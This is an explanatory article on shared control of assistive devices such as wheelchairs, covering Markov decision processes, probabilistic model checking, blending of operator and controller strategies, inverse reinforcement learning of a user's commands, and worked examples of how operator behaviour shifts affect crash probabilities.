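# Modelling a human operator's variable decisions with inverse reinforcement learning and randomised strategies in shared control

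## Shared control and why it needs a model of the operator

In shared control, a person (the operator) and an automatic controller both influence the same action of a machine. Engineers use it in powered wheelchairs, remotely operated robots and unmanned aircraft, usually because the operator knows where to go and the controller has information or reaction speed that the operator lacks. *Virtual Obstacle Avoidance Strategy* (2024), a paper on assisted navigation, describes a scale for mobility devices that runs from the user steering without help to the robot making every navigation decision. Devices in between assist in tight spaces or adapt to the user's habits. Manufacturers would like to promise that such devices are safe, but this is difficult because part of the steering comes from a user whose behaviour they did not design.

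*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) describes a wheelchair that has to cross a room to the exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves around. The designers have data on how the cleaner tends to move, but the operator does not, so the obvious route to the door may well end in a collision. The controller can compute a much safer route, but it may be very different from the one the operator had in mind.

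One way to combine the person and the controller is to switch between them, so that only one steers at a time. In *Intelligent Control System for Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Using Self-Learning Neuro-Fuzzy Approach* (2024), the user's mental commands steer the robot unless the user needs help, in which case the system interrupts the commands and drives by itself. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, quantify the reasons for switching with the example of a robot arm that puts objects in a box. Alone, the controller succeeds with probability 0.85 for small objects and 0.5 for large ones, while a remote operator succeeds with probability 0.95 and 0.75. But the operator can take over only while paying attention, and the controller can only request that attention, which works three times in four. Even simple switching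 therefore needs a model of the operator, in this case a model of attention.

The other way is blending, which combines both commands. A number between 0 and 1, the operator weight, sets how much the operator's choice counts in each situation. Switching is the special case in which the weight is always 0 or 1. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) prefer blending because people usually want to keep as much control as they can, and a switch takes all of it away. They draw this point from earlier research, as their own experiments do not measure user satisfaction.

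### The model and the requirement

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions and, for each state and action, probabilities of the next state. For the wheelchair, a state records the positions of the chair and the cleaner, and the actions are left, right, up and down. In Cubuktepe and colleagues' version, the chair moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and slips into each of two adjoining cells with probability 0.15. The probabilities also account for the cleaner's habits, but they don't specify which action is chosen next.

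A strategy, which many authors call a policy, fills that gap with a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Up until the wall, then right" is a deterministic strategy. A randomised strategy gives each action a probability, for example 0.8 for up and 0.2 for right in a particular cell. Once a strategy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes its induced Markov chain, a process in which chance alone determines what happens next, as in snakes and ladders.

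A specification is a requirement precise enough to check mathematically, such as "the chair reaches the exit without a crash with probability at least 0.7". "The chair is safe" is too vague. Probabilistic model checking uses the model to compute the exact probability that the system meets the specification. It does this by solving equations that relate each state's crash probability to those of the states that can follow it. Simulating ten thousand trips and counting the crashes would give only an estimate.

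Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that guarantees of this kind apply to the model, not to the actual system. If the real cleaner turns left more often than the table allows for, a result that is exact for the model may be wrong for the cleaner. The same applies to the operator, and people's behaviour is much harder to tabulate than a vacuum cleaner's.

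### The crash probability has no single value

Jansen and colleagues use an MDP with two successive decisions, small enough to work out by hand. At the first, action *a* leads to the second decision with probability 0.6 and action *b* with probability 0.4; otherwise the run ends harmlessly. At the second, action *c* leads to the bad state with probability 0.6 and action *d* with probability 0.4. Under the specification, the probability of reaching the bad state must be at most 0.21.

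An operator who always takes *a* and then *c* gets there with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far above the limit. One who always takes *b* and then *d* gets there with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which meets the specification. One who flips a fair coin at each decision gets there with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, slightly above the limit.

The machine and its surroundings are the same in all these cases. An engineer who has only the MDP can say only that the risk is between 0.16 and 0.36, a range that includes the limit of 0.21. To determine whether the system meets its requirement, the engineer has to specify how the operator chooses.

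### Three assumptions about the operator

The most cautious assumption is that the operator may do anything. Model checking supports this directly, since an MDP on its own satisfies a specification only if every possible strategy does. The designer needs no data about people, and nothing an operator does can invalidate the result. However, this assumption reduces the operator's authority. In the small example, the controller has to correct every operator as if they always chose the worse action. If the controller itself always plays safe, the operator's weight can be at most 0.29. Jansen and colleagues find a maximum weight of 0.582 for the coin-flipping operator, about twice as much. A wheelchair built on the cautious assumption handles a slightly hesitant passenger in the same way as one who is trying to hit the vacuum cleaner.

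A designer can instead assume that the operator follows one known set of probabilities, called the operator strategy here and the "human strategy" in the original papers. Both wheelchair papers build on this assumption, which requires data. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that they need 1,060 samples from a person to know the probability of success to within 0.05, with 99 per cent confidence. The guarantee also holds only if the person keeps following the learned strategy. They therefore list as a limitation of their method that the operator must not adapt to the assistance. This is a demanding condition, because someone who notices that the chair avoids obstacles by itself may well stop looking out for them.

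Such a change in how the operator chooses after the model has been fitted is called a behaviour shift. In the small example, a weight of 0.582 keeps the probability of the bad state just inside the limit of 0.21 when the operator chooses by coin flip. If the same operator drifts into taking the worse action every time and the assistance stays the same, that probability rises to about 0.27. The proof contains no error, but its premise about how the operator chooses no longer holds.

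An assumption between these two is that the operator's probabilities stay within a range. If the designer knows only that the operator takes the worse action between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, then the probability of the bad state without any assistance lies between 0.23 and 0.27, which is far narrower than the span from 0.16 to 0.36. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues include models of this general kind, in which the probabilities themselves are uncertain, in their survey. Someone has to justify the endpoints of the range. A very wide range again allows for an operator who tries to crash, with the same loss of authority for everyone else, and a very narrow one fails as soon as the person changes a little. A single strategy looks defensible for a chair with one regular user and a settled routine, at least if someone checks from time to time that it still fits, but not for a chair that a hospital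 lends to a different patient every day.

### Learning the operator's choices by watching

Nobody can ask a wheelchair user to write down an operator strategy, because even an 8 × 8 room with one moving obstacle gives an MDP of 2,304 states, each of which needs its own probabilities. Researchers therefore record the user's commands and apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, which is a score for what happens, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible, whereas IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal and described the whole set of rewards under which a given strategy is the best one. The first difficulty is that the same behaviour can follow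 from different aims, so more than one reward can explain it. For example, a user who keeps to the left of the room may dislike the cleaner or may like the window.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that imitating an expert often doesn't require recovering the expert's true reward. Their algorithm may never find that reward, yet the strategy it produces performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by it. This is enough for teaching a robot to imitate a skill, but not for shared control, because two strategies can score equally well and still choose differently in the cell next to the cleaner, and the crash probability depends on those choices. An operator who needs assistance is also, almost by definition, not optimal. Both wheelchair papers use a later form, maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced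 in 2008. It makes better actions exponentially more likely without making worse ones impossible, and it searches for the reward that makes the recorded paths most probable. It produces a randomised strategy, which a model checker needs as input.

### Two reasons why commands look random

Jansen and colleagues give two reasons for describing an operator's decisions with probabilities. First, the operator may be tired or unable to fully understand the task. The wheelchair user knows where the exit is but cannot predict the cleaner, so the user may choose "up" on one trip and "right" on the next, even when the chair and cleaner are in the same positions. Second, the interface may introduce errors. Their example is a brain-computer interface, which infers commands from recorded brain activity and sometimes infers the wrong one.

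The accuracy of brain-controlled wheelchairs varies widely. In *Brain-Computer Interface application* (2017), healthy subjects steered a wheelchair in four directions by imagining movements, with accuracies between 72 and 100 per cent. *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia* (Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues, 2022) reports on three participants who learned to drive such a chair. Their accuracy was between 43 and 55 per cent before training, and one participant reached 95 per cent by the end, according to Hackster's news report on the study, *"Mutual Learning" Key to Navigation with a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair, Researchers Conclude*.

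A log of commands does not separate the user's own variability from the interface's errors. If an interface recognises "left" 72 per cent of the time, a user who always intends "left" leaves the same record as a user with a flawless interface who picks "left" 72 per cent of the time. The difference does not affect the crash probability, because the chair moves on the command it receives, whatever the user meant. It matters once the decoder is improved or the user practises for some months, as the tetraplegic participants did. The old operator strategy then no longer describes the commands the chair receives, even though the user's intentions are the same. IRL also treats the decoder's errors as the user's preferences. If the interface keeps misreading "up" as "left", the learned reward will include a preference for the left-hand wall that the user does not have.

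Some newer work accounts for the interface's errors during learning. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a system by Batzianoulis and colleagues in which a robot plans its own path and the user vetoes unwelcome movements through a brain signal that accompanies perceived errors. The decoder detected this signal with 70 ± 13 per cent accuracy. The IRL step weights the evidence by the decoder's probabilities, so a doubtful veto counts for less than a clear one. After three to five demonstrations, users had to intervene significantly less often. Fewer interventions suggest that the system is more convenient to use, but they do not bound the probability of a crash.

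### Other ways to model an operator

Engineers were modelling operators for verification long before anyone used IRL for it. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews the field with a focus on aviation. Much of the formal work uses task models, which break an activity such as a landing approach into successively smaller steps. A model checker then searches for combinations of human and machine steps that lead to trouble. These models include human errors only if an analyst adds them.

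Cognitive architectures, of which ACT-R and SOAR are the best known, model the operator in more depth. These programs simulate memory, perception and decision-making, so an error can arise in the simulation along with its cause. Researchers translated one SOAR model of air traffic contingency procedures into a verifiable form and checked its safety properties as the level of autonomy rose. Wang and Pinto nevertheless find such general-purpose models brittle, laborious to build and unsuitable for systematic verification.

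Stochastic models take less effort. Feng and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, modelled an operator as a Markov chain and an unmanned aircraft as an MDP, then used an algorithm to compute the aircraft's controller from the combined model. Such hand-built chains can include workload or fatigue if the modeller adds states for them. Hidden Markov models suit cases where only the operator's commands can be observed and the relevant state, such as the operator's current task, is hidden. Researchers have fitted them to the behaviour of people supervising unmanned vehicles to predict their next actions.

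The IRL method belongs with these stochastic models, but it learns its probabilities from one person's recorded commands, whereas Feng and colleagues specified theirs by hand. It also addresses a shortage, since only one of the twelve entries in Wang and Pinto's comparison of formal models handles probabilities. Wang and Pinto find that stochastic models generally carry over poorly from one task or context to another, and the IRL method shares this weakness. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge it by proposing transfer learning, the reuse of what a system has learned in one setting in another, as future work. For now, each new scenario requires recording the person again.

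## Why strategies are randomised, shown on a five-state example

Maximum-entropy IRL turns a log of commands into probabilities because the recorded command can vary even when the user is in the same state. Fatigue, interface errors and memory can all cause this variation. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that people base their decisions on what they have experienced so far. A wheelchair user who has just had a near miss may keep further away from the vacuum cleaner for a while. If the model's states include only current positions, they leave out the near miss, so the user's caution looks random in the log.

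This explains why the operator strategy is randomised, but not why Jansen and colleagues also randomise the assistance strategy, since a controller doesn't tire and its designers can have it store whatever they want.

### Where a fixed choice is enough

A controller gains nothing from randomising its actions if it steers alone, sees the full state and has a single target to reach or avoid. According to *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), it is well known that deterministic, memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state, suffice for such requirements. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, reports much the same for nearly all single requirements that researchers have studied.

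Jansen and colleagues' five-state example has two decisions with two actions each, which makes four deterministic strategies. These reach the bad state with probability 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. An operator who flips a fair coin at each decision is in effect picking one of the four strategies at random before the start, so the probability of reaching the bad state is the average of the four, 0.25. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so anyone who only wants to avoid the bad state should use the strategy with 0.16 every time.

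An earlier theorem by Martin covers every MDP with a single requirement. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) proves the same result for a controller that observes only part of the state, provided it can remember all its past observations. Randomising does help when two players move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors. It can also help with a single requirement if that requirement concerns entropy, a measure of how uncertain the system's position is. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which a randomised memoryless strategy meets such a requirement but no deterministic memoryless strategy does.

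The wheelchair's controller is randomised because the operator shares the steering, the controller has to meet additional requirements, and its memory is limited. Avoiding a crash would not by itself require randomisation.

### Averaging probabilities instead of commands

Suppose the operator commands "up" and the controller selects "right". As Cubuktepe and colleagues observe, a grid has no action halfway between the two, so a designer cannot blend the commands themselves. Jansen and colleagues give the example of "up" and "down" with equal weight, where a literal average would be no movement. Averaging has the same problem with continuous steering. If the operator steers to pass the cleaner on the left and the controller steers to pass it on the right, the average of the two steering angles leads straight into it.

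Probabilities do have a sensible average. Write h(s, x) for the operator strategy's probability of action x in state s, g(s, x) for the assistance strategy's probability and b(s) for the operator weight. Linear blending then defines the blended probability as

m(s, x) = b(s) · h(s, x) + (1 − b(s)) · g(s, x).

If the operator strategy has 0.8 for "up" and 0.2 for "right", the assistance strategy has 0.1 and 0.9, and the weight is 0.5, the blended strategy has 0.45 for "up" and 0.55 for "right". With a weight of 0.1, which Jansen and colleagues suggest for cells where a collision is likely, "up" drops to 0.17. The blended numbers are never negative and always add up to 1, so the result is a valid strategy whatever the two sides prefer. (A later passage of the 2016 paper prints the formula with the two weights exchanged, but the paper's results fit the version above.)

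While the chair is moving, the operator issues a single command, not a list of probabilities. The controller can follow that command with probability b(s) and otherwise draw an action from its own strategy. Over many visits, this produces exactly the blended probabilities, and it takes almost no computing time. However, the user will find that the chair sometimes obeys "up" in a given cell and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason. Neither wheelchair paper reports what its participants thought of this.

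### Meeting several requirements at once

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three actions and two targets. The first action reaches target one with probability 0.6 and never reaches target two. The second reaches target two with probability 0.8 and never reaches target one. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If a specification requires a probability of at least 0.55 for target one and at least 0.25 for target two, no single action meets both requirements. Choosing between the first and third actions with a fair coin meets them, with probabilities of exactly 0.55 and 0.25.

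The averaging argument for a single requirement does not extend to two targets. Among the fixed plans that a randomised strategy chooses from, at least one must match or beat the strategy's average on target one, and at least one must do so on target two, but they need not be the same plan.

Randour illustrates the point with a commuter who can cycle or take a train that is late three times out of four. The commuter wants both a short average journey and a high probability of getting to work in under 40 minutes. One plan is to keep trying the train, and another is to try it twice and then cycle. Choosing between these plans at random gives a combination of punctuality and average time that no fixed plan can achieve.

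Wheelchair users are in a similar position if the chair has to reach the exit both safely and within a certain expected time. Jansen and colleagues' method accepts both kinds of requirement together but, for practical reasons, considers only memoryless strategies. Etessami and colleagues show that when all the requirements concern the probability of reaching certain states, randomised memoryless strategies can meet any combination of them that any strategy can meet. For richer requirements, such as one that every request eventually receives a response, a controller may need both randomisation and memory.

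### Chance in place of memory

Randour describes a system that must keep returning to two places for ever. Under a deterministic memoryless strategy, the system always makes the same choice at the junction, so it never returns to the second place. One bit of memory lets it alternate between the two. Randomising the choice also works, because if both places have a positive probability at every visit to the junction, the system will keep returning to each of them with probability 1.

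Carr and colleagues apply this idea to partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives an observation that several states may share. In their example, three states share an observation, and the agent must choose "up" or "down" without knowing which of them it is in. Always choosing "up" reaches the goal with probability 2/3. If the agent instead chooses "up" with probability p and "down" otherwise, it is certain to reach the goal eventually from two of the three states, because it can keep trying. From the third, it succeeds with probability p. The overall probability of reaching the goal is 2/3 + p/3, or about 0.97 for p = 0.9.

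This total can get as close to 1 as the designer likes but never reaches it, and at p = 1 the agent no longer varies its choice and the total drops back to 2/3. An agent with memory succeeds every time. From the observation just before the choice, it can work out whether it is in the third state, where it goes "up". It can't tell the other two states apart, but by keeping count of its choices it can alternate between "up" and "down", which succeeds from either state. Randomising can also be slower. At p = 0.9 the first "down" comes on average at the tenth choice, and some runs can't succeed without one.

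Carr and colleagues then used people as a source of randomised strategies. A person steered an agent through randomly generated grids in a simulator, aiming to reach a goal quickly without crashing. The screen showed a map of the goal and the fixed landmarks, and marked which of the eight cells around the agent were blocked. The person did not know the agent's exact position or whether a neighbouring obstacle could move, so they first worked out where the agent was and then headed for the goal. Each run ended when the agent reached the goal or crashed.

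The software counted how often the person chose each action for each observation and turned these frequencies into probabilities. This is behaviour cloning, which copies choices directly and, unlike IRL, does not infer a reward from them. Eight cells that are each free or blocked make 256 possible observations, too many for one person to cover. Carr and colleagues therefore pooled situations that differ only in direction, so that moving right to avoid an obstacle at the bottom left counts together with moving left to avoid one at the top right. They assumed that pooling cut the data they needed by a factor of four, from 1,060 inputs to 265. Where there was no data, every action received the same probability.

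Once there is a strategy for every observation, no choices remain, so a model checker can compute the exact probability of a safe arrival. On a 4 × 4 grid, this probability was initially 0.129. The software then identified the states that contributed most to the failures and placed the person in those situations to choose again. New choices counted more in situations where success was less likely. Three rounds raised the probability to 0.521, then 0.721, then 0.799, and a fourth brought no gain. In another experiment, with the goal fixed in one corner, four rounds raised the probability from 0.225 to 0.636 and shortened the expected route from 13.6 steps to 5.9; the optimum was 5.

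Strategies did better when they were trained on grids similar to the test grid. In a 4 × 4 grid, a strategy learned from training runs of the same size arrived safely with probability 0.503, compared with 0.311 for one learned from 10 × 10 grids. Carr and colleagues don't report how often the person reached the goal while playing, so it is hard to tell how much of the low starting value comes from poor play and how much from replacing the person's memory with random choices.

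They claim an improvement of orders of magnitude over existing tools, but their running times support this only for larger grids. On the 4 × 4 grid, their method took 122 seconds, while an extension of the model checker PRISM took under 5 seconds. On the 6 × 6 grid, the two existing tools ran out of memory, while the new method finished in about five minutes. It still worked on a 10 × 10 grid but ran out of memory at 11 × 11. The drawback is that the person's strategy may not be the best one available.

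In some problems, randomisation also can't replace memory at all. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) proves that, for some families of problems in which the controller must stay safe for ever, a deterministic strategy with memory always succeeds. But any randomised strategy with finite memory that has even a positive probability of success needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

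In Carr and colleagues' setting, the person has left by the time the agent runs, so the copied strategy can't change. In shared control, the person is still issuing commands and may change strategy. The effects of such a change are easiest to follow in an example small enough to work through by hand.

### The example by hand

The five states in Jansen and colleagues' example are two decisions, the bad state and two harmless ends. The riskier action moves the run on with probability 0.6 and the safer one with probability 0.4, so if p is the probability of the riskier action, the run moves on with probability

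0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

It has to move on twice to reach the bad state. If p is the same at both decisions, the probability of ending there is (0.4 + 0.2p)².

For the coin-flipping operator, p = 0.5 gives (0.4 + 0.2p)² = 0.5² = 0.25, above the limit of 0.21. The assistance must lower p until (0.4 + 0.2p)² = 0.21. The square root of 0.21 is 0.4583, so 0.2p = 0.0583 and p = 0.291. The blended strategy may therefore take the riskier action with a probability of at most 29.1 per cent at each decision.

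That lowers the operator's probability of the riskier action by 0.209, and no strategy that meets the specification has a smaller maximum change. Among the four deterministic strategies, only the one that takes the safer action twice stays within the limit, and it changes the operator's probabilities by 0.5. Even with a single safety requirement, a strategy may therefore need to be randomised to stay as close as possible to the operator's behaviour. For a wheelchair with thousands of states, finding the closest acceptable strategy requires an optimisation program.

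The operator weight b can be largest when the controller always takes the safer action, because the riskier action then happens only when the operator chooses it and the operator's choice counts. This has probability 0.5b, which can be at most 0.291, so b can be at most 0.582. At a weight of 0.6, p is at best 0.3, which gives a bad-state probability of 0.2116. This is slightly too high, which is why Jansen and colleagues find no solution from 0.6 upwards.

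The value 0.582 is the largest weight that both decisions can share. The specification would also permit full weight at the first decision and 0.2 at the second, since 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) is again 0.21. Whether that suits the operator better depends on which decision matters more to them, which can't be determined mathematically.

These figures come from the 2016 paper. In a 2019 preprint, Cubuktepe and colleagues reuse the example with the limit printed as "at least 0.21", which contradicts their conclusions about the individual strategies.

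### When the operator starts taking the riskier action

Jansen and colleagues compute assistance for several operator weights, always assuming that the operator keeps choosing by coin flip. Their paper gives no figures for an operator who changes behaviour, but these can be calculated from its numbers. Suppose the controller stays as designed but the operator now takes the riskier action every time.

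With a weight of 0.5, the controller in the original design takes the riskier action with probability 0.083. Blending this with the coin-flipping operator's probability of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.291, as required. If the operator instead always takes the riskier action, the blended probability becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.541, and the probability of the bad state rises to (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.541)² = 0.258. The same calculation gives the other rows.

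| Operator weight | Controller's probability of the riskier action | Bad state, operator flips a coin | Bad state, operator always takes the riskier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.582 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.258 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.219 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

All four designs produce the same blended strategy for the original operator and deviate from that operator's habits by 0.209, so they are equally good by the measure that Jansen and colleagues minimise. They differ in how they respond when the person does something new. In the last row, the change has no effect because the controller ignores the operator's current commands. It takes the riskier action 29 per cent of the time to imitate the operator's recorded habits. A small deviation from someone's past behaviour therefore does not show that the person has control, and a designer has to state both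 the deviation and the weight.

The remedy is to compute the weight for the worst operator the designer wants to allow for. In this example risk always rises with p, so that operator has the highest p in the range. If the operator may take the riskier action up to 70 per cent of the time, the condition is 0.7b ≤ 0.291, and the largest weight is 0.416. If the operator may do anything, the condition becomes b ≤ 0.291, which is the limit of 0.29 under the cautious assumption. The paper does not report these weights either; they are calculated from its example.

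Allowing for a wider range of behaviour leaves ordinary operators with less influence. With a weight of 0.416 and a controller that always plays safe, an operator who still flips the coin has less than three quarters of the influence that a weight of 0.582 would have given, and reaches the bad state with probability 0.195, which is safer than the specification requires. In larger models the worst behaviour can differ from state to state, and finding it requires verifying the model over whole ranges of behaviour, as researchers have done for car drivers.

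A range also covers a case in which the frequencies change although the person has not. Suppose an operator flips one coin per trip and is then either bold at both decisions or careful at both. Randour distinguishes this kind of randomness from a fresh draw at each decision. Without assistance, this operator reaches the bad state with probability (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. Bold trips reach the second decision more often, so a log contains the riskier action in 50 per cent of first decisions and 60 per cent of second ones. A model fitted to these frequencies gives the correct 0.26. If a controller that always chooses the safer action is then added, with an operator weight of 0.5, it lowers the chance of reaching the second decision more for bold trips than for careful ones. The share of riskier commands at that decision falls from 60 to about 56 per cent. In this example the fitted model therefore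 slightly overestimates the risk under assistance, even though the operator has not adapted.

### A bound on the effect of a behaviour shift

A single formula covers everything in the example, but not in a real room. A standard argument in probability theory still gives a general bound by comparing two versions of the system run side by side.

Suppose two copies of the chair start in the same state, with the same controller and operator weights. In the first, the operator behaves as the designer assumed, and in the second, the operator has changed. Let D(s) be the size of the change in the operator's behaviour in state s, defined as half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. With two actions, D(s) is the absolute change in the probability of either one. If the operator goes from choosing both actions equally often to always choosing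 the riskier one, D(s) = 0.5.

At each step, the two copies can share their random draws so that they act alike as often as possible. With probability 1 − b(s), the controller's choice is used, and the action is the same in both copies because the controller is the same. With probability b(s), the operator's choice is used, and the draws can be shared so that the old and new operators' choices differ only with probability D(s). In the example, the coin comes up "riskier" half the time, so these choices differ only in the other half. The probability that the actions first differ at this step is therefore at most b(s) · D(s).

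As long as the actions agree, the surroundings can respond in the same way to both copies, and the copies remain in the same state. If only one of them ends in the bad state, their actions must have differed at some point. The probability of the bad state can thus change by no more than the probability that the actions ever differ:

change in probability ≤ expected sum, over all steps, of b(s) · D(s).

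The expectation is taken over trips with the original operator, whom the designer has already modelled. The argument also holds if the new behaviour depends on earlier events in the trip, such as how often the controller has overruled the operator, as long as D measures the shift at each step given that history.

For the five-state example at weight 0.5, each decision contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The first decision always takes place and the second takes place with probability 0.458, so the bound is 0.25 × 1.458 = 0.365. The actual increase was 0.048. The bound is loose because it treats every difference in action as if the choice decided between safety and a crash, whereas here the riskier action raises the probability of moving on by only 0.2.

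Taking this into account gives an exact change of 0.048. The shift adds 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.458 = 0.023 at the first decision and 0.508 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.025 at the second, which the changed operator reaches with probability 0.508. Calculating the exact change requires knowing precisely how the operator has changed, while the looser bound requires only the size of the shift.

That looseness is a serious problem on long trips. Over 30 moves with a weight of 0.5 and a shift of only 0.05 in every state, the bound allows the crash probability to rise by 0.75, which rules out almost nothing. With a weight of 0.1, it allows a rise of 0.15. To guarantee a rise of at most 0.02 at weight 0.5, the designer would need to know that the average shift stays below about 0.0013. Even with 1,060 commands recorded in a single state, the designer could estimate the probability of one action there only to within about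 0.05.

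## Learning a wheelchair user's strategy from logged commands

The wheelchair model has 2,304 states, and no user will issue 1,060 commands in any one of them. A realistic log has a few commands for some states and none for many others, but the designer still needs action probabilities for every state the chair might enter.

Jansen and colleagues and Cubuktepe and colleagues gathered their logs in a simulation. Five participants each steered a chair across an 8 × 8 grid to a target cell while trying never to share a cell with one moving obstacle, the vacuum cleaner. A commanded move succeeds with probability 0.7, and a chair that would run into a wall stays where it is. The cleaner follows a fixed randomised strategy, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the two movements, as Cubuktepe and colleagues explain. If the cleaner goes left with probability 0.4, the probability that the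 chair moves up as commanded and the cleaner goes left is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The two positions could combine in 4,096 ways, but Jansen and colleagues count only the 2,304 reachable combinations and don't explain which ones they exclude.

Both papers fit a separate strategy to each participant but give detailed results for only one. That participant's fitted strategy reaches the target safely with probability 0.546 in both papers, so the papers probably use the same data. Neither paper reports how many commands any participant issued, whether any participant uses a wheelchair in daily life, or how well a fitted strategy predicted commands left out of the fit.

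### From a log to a few weights

IRL describes each state by a few numbers, called features. Cubuktepe and colleagues give the distance to the goal and the distance to the obstacle as examples. The method assumes that the cost of being in a state is a weighted sum of its features. With the sign reversed, the cost becomes a reward:

r(s) = w₁ · f₁(s) + w₂ · f₂(s) + …

This assumption leaves only two weights to learn from the log, one for each feature. Without it, there would be 6,912 probabilities to learn for the whole grid, because an operator strategy with four actions has three free probabilities in each state.

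To find them, the method adds up each feature over all the steps of a trip and averages the totals over the recorded trips. It then looks for a strategy whose trips have the same average totals. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, point out that this condition does not determine a single strategy. A real person makes mistakes, so usually no optimal strategy matches their totals, but many randomised strategies do. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had chosen among them by taking the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as the least committal choice, because it adds no assumption beyond the matching totals.

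Choosing the maximum-entropy forecast also has a practical justification. Suppose a forecaster's penalty grows as the probability given to the person's actual choice shrinks. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, among all forecasts based on the same totals, the maximum-entropy forecast, which spreads probability as evenly as those totals allow, has the smallest worst-case penalty.

### From weights to action probabilities

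For given weights, the method computes action probabilities by working backwards from the end of a trip. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The equations in Ziebart and colleagues are then

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′,

V(s) = r(s) + ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a,

probability of a in s = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, x), summed over all actions x.

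Q is the average value of where an action leads, and V is the value of a state. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a softened maximum. For the values 20 and 10 it is 20.00005, almost exactly the larger value, but for 2 and 1 it is 2.31. Replacing it with the ordinary maximum gives the standard Bellman equations for an optimal strategy, so the versions here are called the soft Bellman equations. The third line is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, in which a person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

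For example, a cell might have only two actions worth considering, "up" and "right". "Up" leads with probability 0.7 to a cell of value 3 and with probability 0.15 each to cells of value 1 and 2, so its Q is 2.55. "Right" leads with the same probabilities to cells of value 2, 1 and 0, so its Q is 1.55. Because the difference is 1, the model gives "up" a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent. If every value were ten times as large, the difference would be 10 and "up" would be almost certain. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently someone chooses as well as what they like.

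The method then runs forwards. From the starting cell, it multiplies action probabilities by movement probabilities to find how often a simulated trip would visit each state, and adds up the features along the way. This gives the expected totals under the current weights. Theorem 2 in Ziebart and colleagues shows which way to move each weight: the slope of the log-likelihood, the measure of how probable the weights make the recorded choices, is

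observed feature total − expected feature total.

Suppose one feature counts the steps spent next to the cleaner. If the participant averaged two such steps per trip and the current weights predict three, the slope is −1. The search then lowers the weight, which reduces the value of cells next to the cleaner, so the next simulated trips stay further away from the cleaner. The search stops when the predicted and observed totals match for every feature. Because the problem is convex, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one.

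### Why a chair that slips needs the causal version

The 2008 method assigns probabilities to whole paths, which works well when an action always has the same result. When movement is random, it sums over future states, weighting each by its probability and by the exponential of its reward. According to Ziebart and colleagues, this family of methods treats information about the future as if available from the start. But a wheelchair user choosing "up" doesn't yet know whether the chair will slip.

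A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A shortcut past the cleaner is worth 3 if the chair moves as commanded, with probability 0.7, and −10 if it slips and crashes, with probability 0.3. A detour is worth 0. On average the shortcut is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9, so the soft Bellman equations give it a probability of 29 per cent. Summing over outcomes first gives 0.7 × e³ + 0.3 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 14.1, against 1 for the detour. The shortcut is then 93 per cent likely, because the crash adds almost nothing to the sum, as if the user could choose not to slip.

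The causal-entropy version of 2010 avoids this by measuring the randomness of each action given only what has happened up to that point. The equations in the previous section use this form, but both wheelchair papers cite the 2008 method for their fits and refer to work on causal entropy only for their sample-size bound. The papers don't say which version was used, and the two could produce noticeably different operator strategies in a grid where three in ten moves don't go as intended.

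Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy 100-step attempts at hovering. They compared it with an earlier method that searches for a cost under which the demonstrated flights would be optimal. That method did poorly because no cost makes such noisy flights optimal. The maximum-entropy strategy matched the average cost of the demonstrations, which is guaranteed when the true cost is built from the features matched in the fit.

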